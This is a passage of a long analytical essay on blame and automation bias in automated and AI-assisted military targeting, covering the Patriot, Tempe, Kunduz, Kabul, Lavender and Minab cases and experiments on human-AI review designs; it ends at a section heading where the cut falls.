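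*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, examined why the crews trusted the system so much. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which relied on rote drills, did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after a 12-year focus on ballistic missiles. Hawley warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

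The Patriot investigators traced the operators' errors back to designers, trainers and commanders, which a moral crumple zone is supposed to prevent. They moved the blame away from the operators without placing it on anyone else, and none of these accounts mentions a penalty for the designers, trainers or commanders either.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 final report that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and lost the history of her movement each time the label changed. Uber had set the Volvo's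 own automatic emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car warned Vasquez only a fraction of a second before it hit Herzberg.

Vasquez could have seen what was happening by looking through the windscreen, whereas the Patriot crew had to rely on the machine. But she was looking down, and the Board concluded that she had been watching her phone. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for a poor safety culture, for supervising its drivers badly, and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had previously cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

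Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, according to Elish, who wrote before the case reached court. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, which had by then settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

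This case comes closest to a moral crumple zone, but it fits only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job, so it is hard to say she deserved no blame. The claim that blaming the operator protects the organisation is more convincing. Uber chose the software, disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, yet only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. The Safety Board did criticise the company, so the public record divided the blame more evenly than the criminal law did.

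### Two strikes that people decided

Some targeting errors owe little to automation and provide a baseline for comparison. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off early without a full briefing. The coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched the description of their target, and chose the hospital. Just before they fired, they sent its position to their headquarters, where no one recognized it as that of a hospital on the no-strike list. In the later strike on the school in Minab, the military also reportedly had information that might have prevented the attack.

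The US military's investigation blamed human error, made worse by equipment failures. It found that some of those involved had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement, but that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges.

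On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was carrying explosives for Islamic State. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, but the Air Force's inspector general thought the child was easy to miss in real time. The inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

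The Kabul analysts made ambiguous evidence fit a story, as the operator on the Vincennes may have done, though they had hours to reconsider and he had only a few minutes. Both strikes support Heller's point that human warfare already produces wrongful deaths for which nobody faces criminal punishment. They also show that the same armed forces can treat two serious human errors very differently.

### What separates the cases

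| Incident | Killed | What might have revealed the error | Who decided on punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Altitude readout on a console | US military and Secretary of Defense | None; one letter of censure withdrawn |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | A longer wait, or better communications | US military | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Unclear from the published summary | US military | None |
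| Tempe, 2018 | 1 | The view through the windscreen | Civilian prosecutors and court | Driver convicted; company not charged |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | The no-strike list | US military | 16 people disciplined |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Drone video | US military | None |

How much control people had does not explain who was punished. Neither the Patriot crew, who had a minute and a misleading screen, nor the Kabul analysts, who had eight hours and live video, faced discipline.

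Which institution assigned the blame may matter more. An armed force owns the machine and employs its operator, and it can defend both by blaming the enemy, the other side's transponder or the confusion of battle. Elish's idea assumes that protecting the technology means blaming the operator, but the Pentagon did not have to blame the crew of the Vincennes to protect Aegis. The civilian court that handled Vasquez's case had no similar reason to protect her.

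Vasquez had also broken a simple rule that any juror could understand, whereas judging how bad it is to misread a radar track during a gun battle takes expertise. In a targeting cell, the nearest equivalent to watching a phone would be approving strikes without opening the pictures.

The Kunduz case shows that armed forces do sometimes discipline their own people. Investigators found breaches of the rules there but none in Kabul. However, Médecins Sans Frontières was a famous organisation that could keep the attack in the news, while the family in Kabul had much less influence. Either difference could explain why the outcomes differed so much.

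Six incidents are too few to decide between these explanations. Tempe led to the only conviction, but it was also the only civilian case and the only one in which the operator was looking at a phone, so we can't tell which difference mattered. All six are also well-known disasters, and armed forces may treat obscure ones differently. Records of formal punishment also leave out people whose careers ended quietly. Experiments on blame can change one factor at a time, as the study of the hospital nurse did, but their participants have no institutional interest in protecting an army.

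The military cases still suggest that an officer who relies on good software and carries out a wrongful strike is less likely to become a scapegoat than Elish's idea implies. The greater risk may be that nobody is held responsible for the strike. Some people will see that as fair, as White's father did. It can also help investigators, since witnesses who do not fear punishment have less reason to hide what went wrong.

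But if nobody has to answer for a fault, it may also go uncorrected. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account that the ship's identification systems had broken down 11 times a day on average. Aircrew made unauthorised disclosures about the incident. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes investigators, who found that the aircrew were upset because nobody was acting to prevent a repeat and "there seemed to be a lack of accountability".

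## The record of war: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used AI to do the work of a targeting cell, drawing up long lists of people and places to attack. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published a full account of what the software contributed, and much of the evidence therefore comes from journalists and unnamed officers.

### Lavender and the Gospel

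Israel's military has used two decision-support systems in Gaza that became widely known through +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender recommends people. Yuval Abraham's *A mass assassination factory* (2023) cites Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, as saying that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

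Abraham's later article, *Lavender* (2024), relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. By their account, the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and concluded that 90% were right. After that, officers could adopt its list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described having "zero added-value as a human" and spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting wings.

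That is slightly too harsh. By the earlier override arithmetic, review helps if it removes wrong answers far more often than right ones, and rejecting women would have removed almost no correct selections. But the check could not catch a man who shared a militant's name or carried a phone that a militant used to own. If 10% of 37,000 selections were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list, and the check would have removed only the women among them.

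The officers also said the army changed its definition of a militant. When the definition was broad, Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers as militants. Better software would not have fixed this, because people had chosen the definition.

Lavender's reported record doesn't show that it was a better analyst than the officers who used it. The 90% figure came from comparing its selections with the judgment of people who had examined them by hand, so the army was treating careful human analysis as more reliable. Lavender's advantage was speed. One officer also saw an advantage in the machine's coldness, since many of the soldiers had just lost friends. That is close to Arkin's argument for robots without emotions, although a machine without emotions can still select the wrong man.

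The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. The military's account and the reports it disputes could both be partly true. Officers could spend only 20 seconds on the independent verification that regulations require, and they could use a database that ranks people as a target list.

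Several important claims lack independent support. The Guardian published the six officers' testimony at the same time as +972, but it got the testimony from Abraham, so its report is not a second source. Nobody outside the military has examined the software or the sample behind the 90% figure. The public also cannot tell how many of the 37,000 people were attacked by the army, or how many of those attacks depended on Lavender alone.

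Other parts of the story have better support. For *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They reported that the military quickly used up its pre-war list of targets and used AI on a vast scale to find more. They also found an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, close to the 15 or 20 that Abraham's sources gave for an attack on a junior militant.

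These limits may have mattered more than the software's errors. Suppose an army attacks 100 men on a list that is 90% accurate, and each strike also kills the 15 bystanders the limit permits. Ten people die because the software misidentified them, and 1,500 die as bystanders. Few strikes may have reached the limit, but even perfect identification would not have reduced the bystander deaths. The officers who set the limit knew roughly how many it allowed, and the software's accuracy does not excuse them for those deaths.

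### The school in Minab

At least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz, on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. The school's staff decided to send the children home and started telephoning parents. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who told him that their father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions, went back, and found two burned bodies that he believes were theirs.

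The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Its building was part of the base until Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound.

Counts of the dead vary. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 people, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168. The Associated Press gives that figure as the total, but *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report republished by KSL, attributes a count of 168 children and 14 teachers to state media. The UN special rapporteur on education told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died, according to a UN transcript.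 Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission later put the toll at more than 150, about 120 of them children. Airwars has the firmest figure because it counted named individuals, although it had to work from open sources while Iran restricted the internet and families feared speaking out.

### How the school stayed on the target list

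Satellite pictures had shown the change for years. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The American target database still listed the building as a naval facility.

One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

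Old pictures do not fully explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the entrances and the play area were already there. Someone who had checked it to see whether the building was still military might have found the answer. Few people had reason to check, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's missiles priority over its navy, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used the agency's outdated information to create the coordinates.

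CNN's sources said the software used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

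Human checks had also weakened. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help commanders make sure targets are military. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating no-strike lists that staff already knew were out of date. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

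### What Maven contributed

The Maven Smart System was part of the campaign from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it, including which munitions to use. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification, and simulated battles.

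Reports disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice if busy officers turn most points of interest into targets.

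Early reports blamed people rather than software for the Minab school strike. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Officials told The New York Times that military investigators had considered whether AI models or other data tools were at fault, but that human error was the more likely cause. By September, however, Bloomberg had reported that Maven had recommended the site and that investigators cited overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats the claim about Maven's recommendation, but notes that AI's role remained unresolved in late October because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

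These accounts can be reconciled. People may have left a false entry in the database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and other people may have approved that recommendation. In that case, the error would have begun with human intelligence work, as Albergotti's sources said, but the software would have helped it reach the launch crew. "Overreliance on AI" would also be a criticism of the people who relied on it.

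The most important question is how much Maven changed what the approvers did. Its recommendation may have made little difference if the school would have been on the first day's list anyway because the database recorded it as a naval facility. But if planners needed hundreds of additional targets at short notice and used Maven to pull old entries from the database, the recommendation may have mattered a great deal. It could also have made an old claim look like a new finding, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 treated one another's agreement as extra evidence. The public evidence is not enough to establish which of these happened in Minab.

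General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision to strike. He is very likely right, since every account describes commanders approving targets. But human approval explains little here, because the people who approved the strike apparently accepted that the building was a naval facility, the fact they most needed to check.

### How long there was to look

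A fast machine can leave reviewers without time to find an error. A staff of 20 that had to review 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of a war would need to review about 52 an hour. If all 20 worked without sleep, as the table assumes, each would have 23 minutes per target. If half were asleep at any time, that would fall to about 11 and a half minutes.

| Pace | Targets per hour | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
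|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first day | 42 | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in 96 hours | 52 | 23 minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day, Maven's reported capacity | 208 | Just under 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, an American army ambition | 1,000 | 72 seconds |

In 23 minutes, a reviewer could compare a building with a recent satellite picture, if one is available, and perhaps look it up on a public map, but could not trace every claim in an intelligence file. In 72 seconds, a reviewer could do little more than read the entry and see the building listed as a "naval facility". The staff at Central Command may have been much larger or smaller than 20, so these figures describe what a given pace allows rather than what happened.

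The reported 20 seconds per person in Gaza was a choice. At that speed, twenty officers could have checked all 37,000 names in just over ten hours. At 23 minutes per name, they would have needed about a month of continuous work, or a staff several times larger to finish sooner. Such checks would have delayed strikes, and some militants might have used the delay to attack. But according to Abraham's sources, the army often attacked these men at home with their families, and it could have checked who they were before they got home.

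The school was even better suited to a slower check, because it could not move and the US government knew when it intended to start the war. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had carried a warning about old intelligence, and rechecking each one took 20 minutes, 20 people could have finished in five hours. If that was still too slow, commanders could have left those 300 targets for the second day.

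### Negligence or recklessness

In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission concluded that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found no evidence that the school had been used for military purposes. The mission also found that American forces had directed the strikes at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which it called recklessness. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the failure to verify the target went "beyond mere negligence".

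Anzalone describes the mission as finding that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". Here "intentionally" means that the missiles hit the building the Americans had aimed at. The mission did not find that anyone knew it was a school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* similarly says that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, so its destruction was not a side effect of attacking the base next door.

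The finding depends on recklessness, which is generally not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. The mission also attributed recklessness to a state, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person knew. The mission had no access to Iran, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that its report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, videos and expert information (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). That evidence covered Iran's repression of protesters as well as the war, and most of it could show little about what American officers were thinking.

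According to Reuters, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fit easily with the other accounts, because intelligence about one man's whereabouts would have to be recent, while the reported database error was years old. Both could have contributed, for instance if new intelligence placed the commander at the base and the old entry marked the school as part of it. The Pentagon's inquiry should be able to explain the discrepancy.

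The bypassed warnings are the strongest reason to think that someone was reckless. A commander who overrides a warning that the intelligence is badly out of date has been told about the risk and chosen to take it, unlike an officer who trusts accurate software. The commander would have a better excuse if the warning appeared on hundreds of entries, most of them still correct, because it would mean only that the information was old. But a commander who had time to recheck a fixed building would still struggle to justify the risk.

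Human Rights Watch (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in March, before CNN reported the warnings. It held that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war rather than a "blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. This conclusion requires no proof of anyone's state of mind, and it is easier to accept on the public evidence because the military clearly could have compared the building with recent imagery.

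### An unpublished inquiry

Cohen reports that the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. In March the Pentagon gave a separate investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to members of Congress, the general submitted an initial report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July about two dozen Democratic senators were still demanding the findings.

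CNN's sources think the delay was deliberate. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant intelligence. The year before, the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source told CNN that senior leaders did not want a repeat. A US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many people.

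That plausibly explains some of the delay. But after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. It could have done the same for Minab while it continued to investigate who was at fault. Trump instead told reporters in June that he did not think the United States had hit the school, and later suggested that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

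In March, Human Rights Watch called on the United States to publish the findings of the inquiry into the strike and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. The inquiry was still unpublished in September, when witnesses at the hearing in Congress questioned whether human approval ensures human control. It could have tested this against a real strike. By late October, no discipline for the strike had become public either.

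So far, Minab looks more like a failure of accountability than a responsibility gap. If CNN's sources are right, identifiable commanders had the power to hold back the strike and reason to doubt the intelligence. They may therefore meet the conditions for blame, but the public does not know who they are. Minab is also not a clear case of a moral crumple zone, because nobody has publicly taken the blame. As with the military accidents, the institution that could name someone at fault would damage itself by doing so.

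### Was the machine the better analyst?

Minab is a poor test of what a person should do when the machine is the better analyst, because there is little evidence that Maven was. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. At those overall rates, an officer who deferred to Maven over human analysts would have made the target list less accurate.

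Those figures predate changes to both Maven and the models inside it. They also measure how well software recognises objects in pictures, which may not have mattered at Minab. If the software took the words "naval facility" from the database, it never used its ability to recognise buildings. An excellent analyst who trusted the same entry would have made the same mistake.

Maven was clearly better at handling large numbers of targets quickly. This is a military advantage, but it does not give an officer the excuse that superior analysis would. If the software is just faster than she is, deferring to it only lets her approve more strikes in the same time, and she needs some other reason to believe they are lawful.

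Better AI might well have caught this error. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the target database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Reuters (2026) found that the school had an official website, and that archived copies showed the school stood beside the Guard's compound. Current language models could search for such a page in seconds. A system that could also read the analyst's note from 2019 would have had even clearer evidence of the error.

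Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible response to a database that nobody can keep up to date by hand. It uses software to look for reasons not to strike, which is safer than using it only to find more targets. A false alarm usually wastes an hour of someone's time, but missing a real reason not to strike can kill a classroom of children.

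But CNN reported that commanders had already received automated warnings and bypassed them. A warning that the building appears to be a school would be harder to dismiss than a warning that the intelligence is old, though it might still not stop a strike if the same commanders could override it in the same hurry. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so few people may be left who can judge whether an alarm is false.

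AI checks could also make people worry less about the targets that pass. Without such checks, a careful officer who sees an entry from 2019 has some reason to doubt it. If software has searched maps and the web and found no problem, she will probably worry less, and usually she will be right. But a school that opened last month in a former barracks, with no website and no new satellite picture, would also pass the check.

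## Trials of team designs meant to keep people judging

If software has already searched for reasons not to strike, an officer has less reason to look for them herself. Designers have proposed several ways to keep her thinking, such as asking for her answer before showing her the software's, or making her explain her answer. Most tests of these methods took place in medicine, criminal justice or simulated emergencies, often with a machine no better than the people using it.

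### Judging before seeing the answer

If an officer has to record her own identification of a truck before the software shows its answer, she cannot simply adopt that answer. The record would also help an inquiry tell whether she judged each truck or approved whatever appeared, although she could still enter a careless guess.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order on 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the last. In the last case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

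But the 66% was measured before people had seen the AI's wrong verdict. Once they had seen it and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's verdict first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, also found no lasting benefit from judging first. After seeing the AI's verdicts, 31% of those who had judged first were right about all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

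Few people fully accepted the wrong verdict. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, while 67 settled on "medium". Such doubt could be useful in a targeting cell, but a screen offering only "approve" and "reject" would hide it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used a machine that was clearly better than the people. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 43 answered before consulting it and 27 could use it from the start. Graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps:

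| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two groups with AI could be due to chance, but doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better, by about nine points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Committing to an answer first may therefore have reduced accuracy. It also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who did not follow the instructions.

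The AI's answers also shifted towards the doctors'. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. An army could prevent this by hiding the officer's answer until the software has recorded its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes such a workflow, in which the AI finishes its ranked list before the doctor uploads hers.

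People's judgments also move towards the machine's. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), expert raters and an AI were about equally accurate on 100 cases (83.7% and 83.0%). The raters' scores improved after they saw the AI's answers, but agreement on the most likely diagnosis also rose, from 66% to 77%. An army that relies on several officers to catch one another's mistakes would lose some of that protection if they all saw the same AI answer.

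Having people answer before they see the software's answer may be most useful for deciding which cases to check again. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the officer and the software disagree about 185. Spending ten minutes rechecking each of these would take a cell of 20 people about an hour and a half, and could expose up to 43 of the software's 50 errors. The other seven would get through because the officer had made the same mistakes. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that a human auditor or committee examine disagreements, but they did not test this.

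### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Software could circle the long frame on a truck and leave the officer to decide whether it is a set of launch rails. Many experiments have instead added an explanation to the machine's verdict, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It cites five studies with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

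The finding about effort suggests that evidence would help most when it is easier to check than to find. A playground beside a supposed barracks may be hard to find among thousands of pictures, but an officer can check it in seconds once the software points to it. If the software claims that a man's phone contacts resemble a militant's, the officer may have to repeat the whole analysis to check that claim.

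Withholding the verdict also reduces accuracy if the officer is the worse analyst and the evidence does not improve her judgment. Giving people less help doesn't necessarily make them think more carefully. In one experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better.

### Pauses and written reasons

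A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. Examples from medicine and aviation include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

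Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent, a task somewhat like deciding whether a person is a threat. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* reports that some studies found forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike may also have had alert fatigue.

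Extra time did not make people in Shaw and Nave's experiments less likely to follow wrong advice, so a legal minimum decision time may not help either. It would also prove only that time had passed. A written reason is better evidence of thought, but an officer can type "launch rails visible" because the software has just displayed those words. Her reason would be stronger evidence if she wrote it before seeing the software's reason, or if it mentioned something the software had missed. Thirty seconds of writing per target would add just over eight hours of work per 1,000 targets, or 25 minutes for each member of a cell of 20.

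### Planted errors

Dell'Acqua's theory suggests that people stop checking when they expect to find few mistakes. An army could give officers more mistakes to find by secretly adding false recommendations to the machine's list and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.

Planting errors would also let an army measure what share of wrong answers an officer corrects and what share of right answers she overturns, which together determine whether her review helps. The army can rarely calculate these shares from real strikes because it often never learns which targets were wrong. If she catches 8 of 20 planted errors and rejects 5 of 100 targets that other analysts have confirmed, her rates are 40% and 5%. By the earlier arithmetic, her review would then reduce accuracy if the software is right 95% of the time.

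Planting false recommendations could backfire. Adding 50 to a list of 1,000 that already contains 50 errors would raise the share that are wrong from one in 20 to about one in ten. An officer who got used to that rate might reject too many sound recommendations. She might also learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at spotting real errors. And someone would have to make sure that no planted target ever reached a crew.

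Agudo and colleagues planted errors too, but only to see how people responded. Telling officers what they missed may not be enough, since wrong advice still misled people who got feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

### A reviewer who argues against the strike

An army could appoint a second officer to argue against each strike. She might ask why a supposed launcher is parked beside a school, or whether the picture is seven years old. But if she has to object to every target, the approving officer can't learn anything from the fact that she objected, and still has to judge whether her argument is good.

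In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI similarly criticised both its own answers and the doctor's. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This is encouraging, but the AI gave its own diagnosis along with the criticism, so we can't tell which helped. The AI also left out the joint analysis in 10% of these cases. A human critic might do better, but would need time, separate information, and superiors who tolerate objections.

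### Handing moral decisions to people

Software could make the routine decisions and leave the moral ones to people. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) describes one version, in which the machine recognises morally sensitive situations and hands them over. Van Diggelen works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that has tested such designs, in one case with Delft University of Technology.

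Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, put 72 people in charge of a simulated firefighting robot. The robot used a formula to estimate each decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. Sending firefighters to rescue a badly injured victim, for example, became more sensitive as the building came closer to collapse. The robot handed participants the decisions that scored above a threshold and made the rest itself, but participants could take any decision back. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, a cautious one that handed over 71% of decisions and a more independent one that handed over 19%.

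All participants saw the sensitivity score. Some also saw how each factor had contributed to it, while others saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially sensitive ones that the independent robot had kept.

Taking a decision back does not show that a person reasoned well about it. One participant did so because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", which explains why a person should decide but not what the decision should be. The researchers also scored meaningful human control using five measures, including how well people understood the situation and how responsible they felt. The weakest measure determined the score. Explaining the consequences did not raise the score, which averaged 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the independent one.

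Surveys had suggested that people became uncomfortable with a robot deciding once sensitivity reached 4.2, so the researchers thought participants should take back any decision the independent robot kept at or above that level. Participants took back only 27% of these decisions. Nearly half of the participants noticed no difference between the robots, so having the right to take over did not ensure that they knew when to use it.

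In targeting, the software would also have to identify which decisions are sensitive. If it had relied on the database's words "naval facility" at Minab, it would probably have classified the school as a routine target and made the decision without referring it to a person.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure meaningful human control directly. Twenty-one people with no medical background played doctors in a pandemic and had to divide three intensive care beds and six ward beds among 16 patients. They did this in four ways: deciding alone, deciding with an AI's advice, assigning some patients to the AI, and giving the AI their values in advance and letting it decide for all the patients.

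The researchers measured three kinds of control. First, they asked participants how much control they felt, and the answers did not differ significantly between designs. Second, they checked decisions against ethical guidelines. People followed the guidelines most often when they divided the patients with the AI, and next most often when it advised them. Third, they compared decisions with participants' stated views on whether age, gender, marital status or profession should matter, and found no relationship in any design. They concluded that their questions had probably failed to capture people's moral values.

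The researchers acknowledge that following guidelines is weak evidence of control, because a team can follow them by coincidence. The measure could also penalise good reasoning, because an expert had judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. A participant who sent a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward, to save the last intensive care bed for someone sicker, would therefore lose marks. The researchers believe some participants did this but could not confirm it.

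### Humans as handlers
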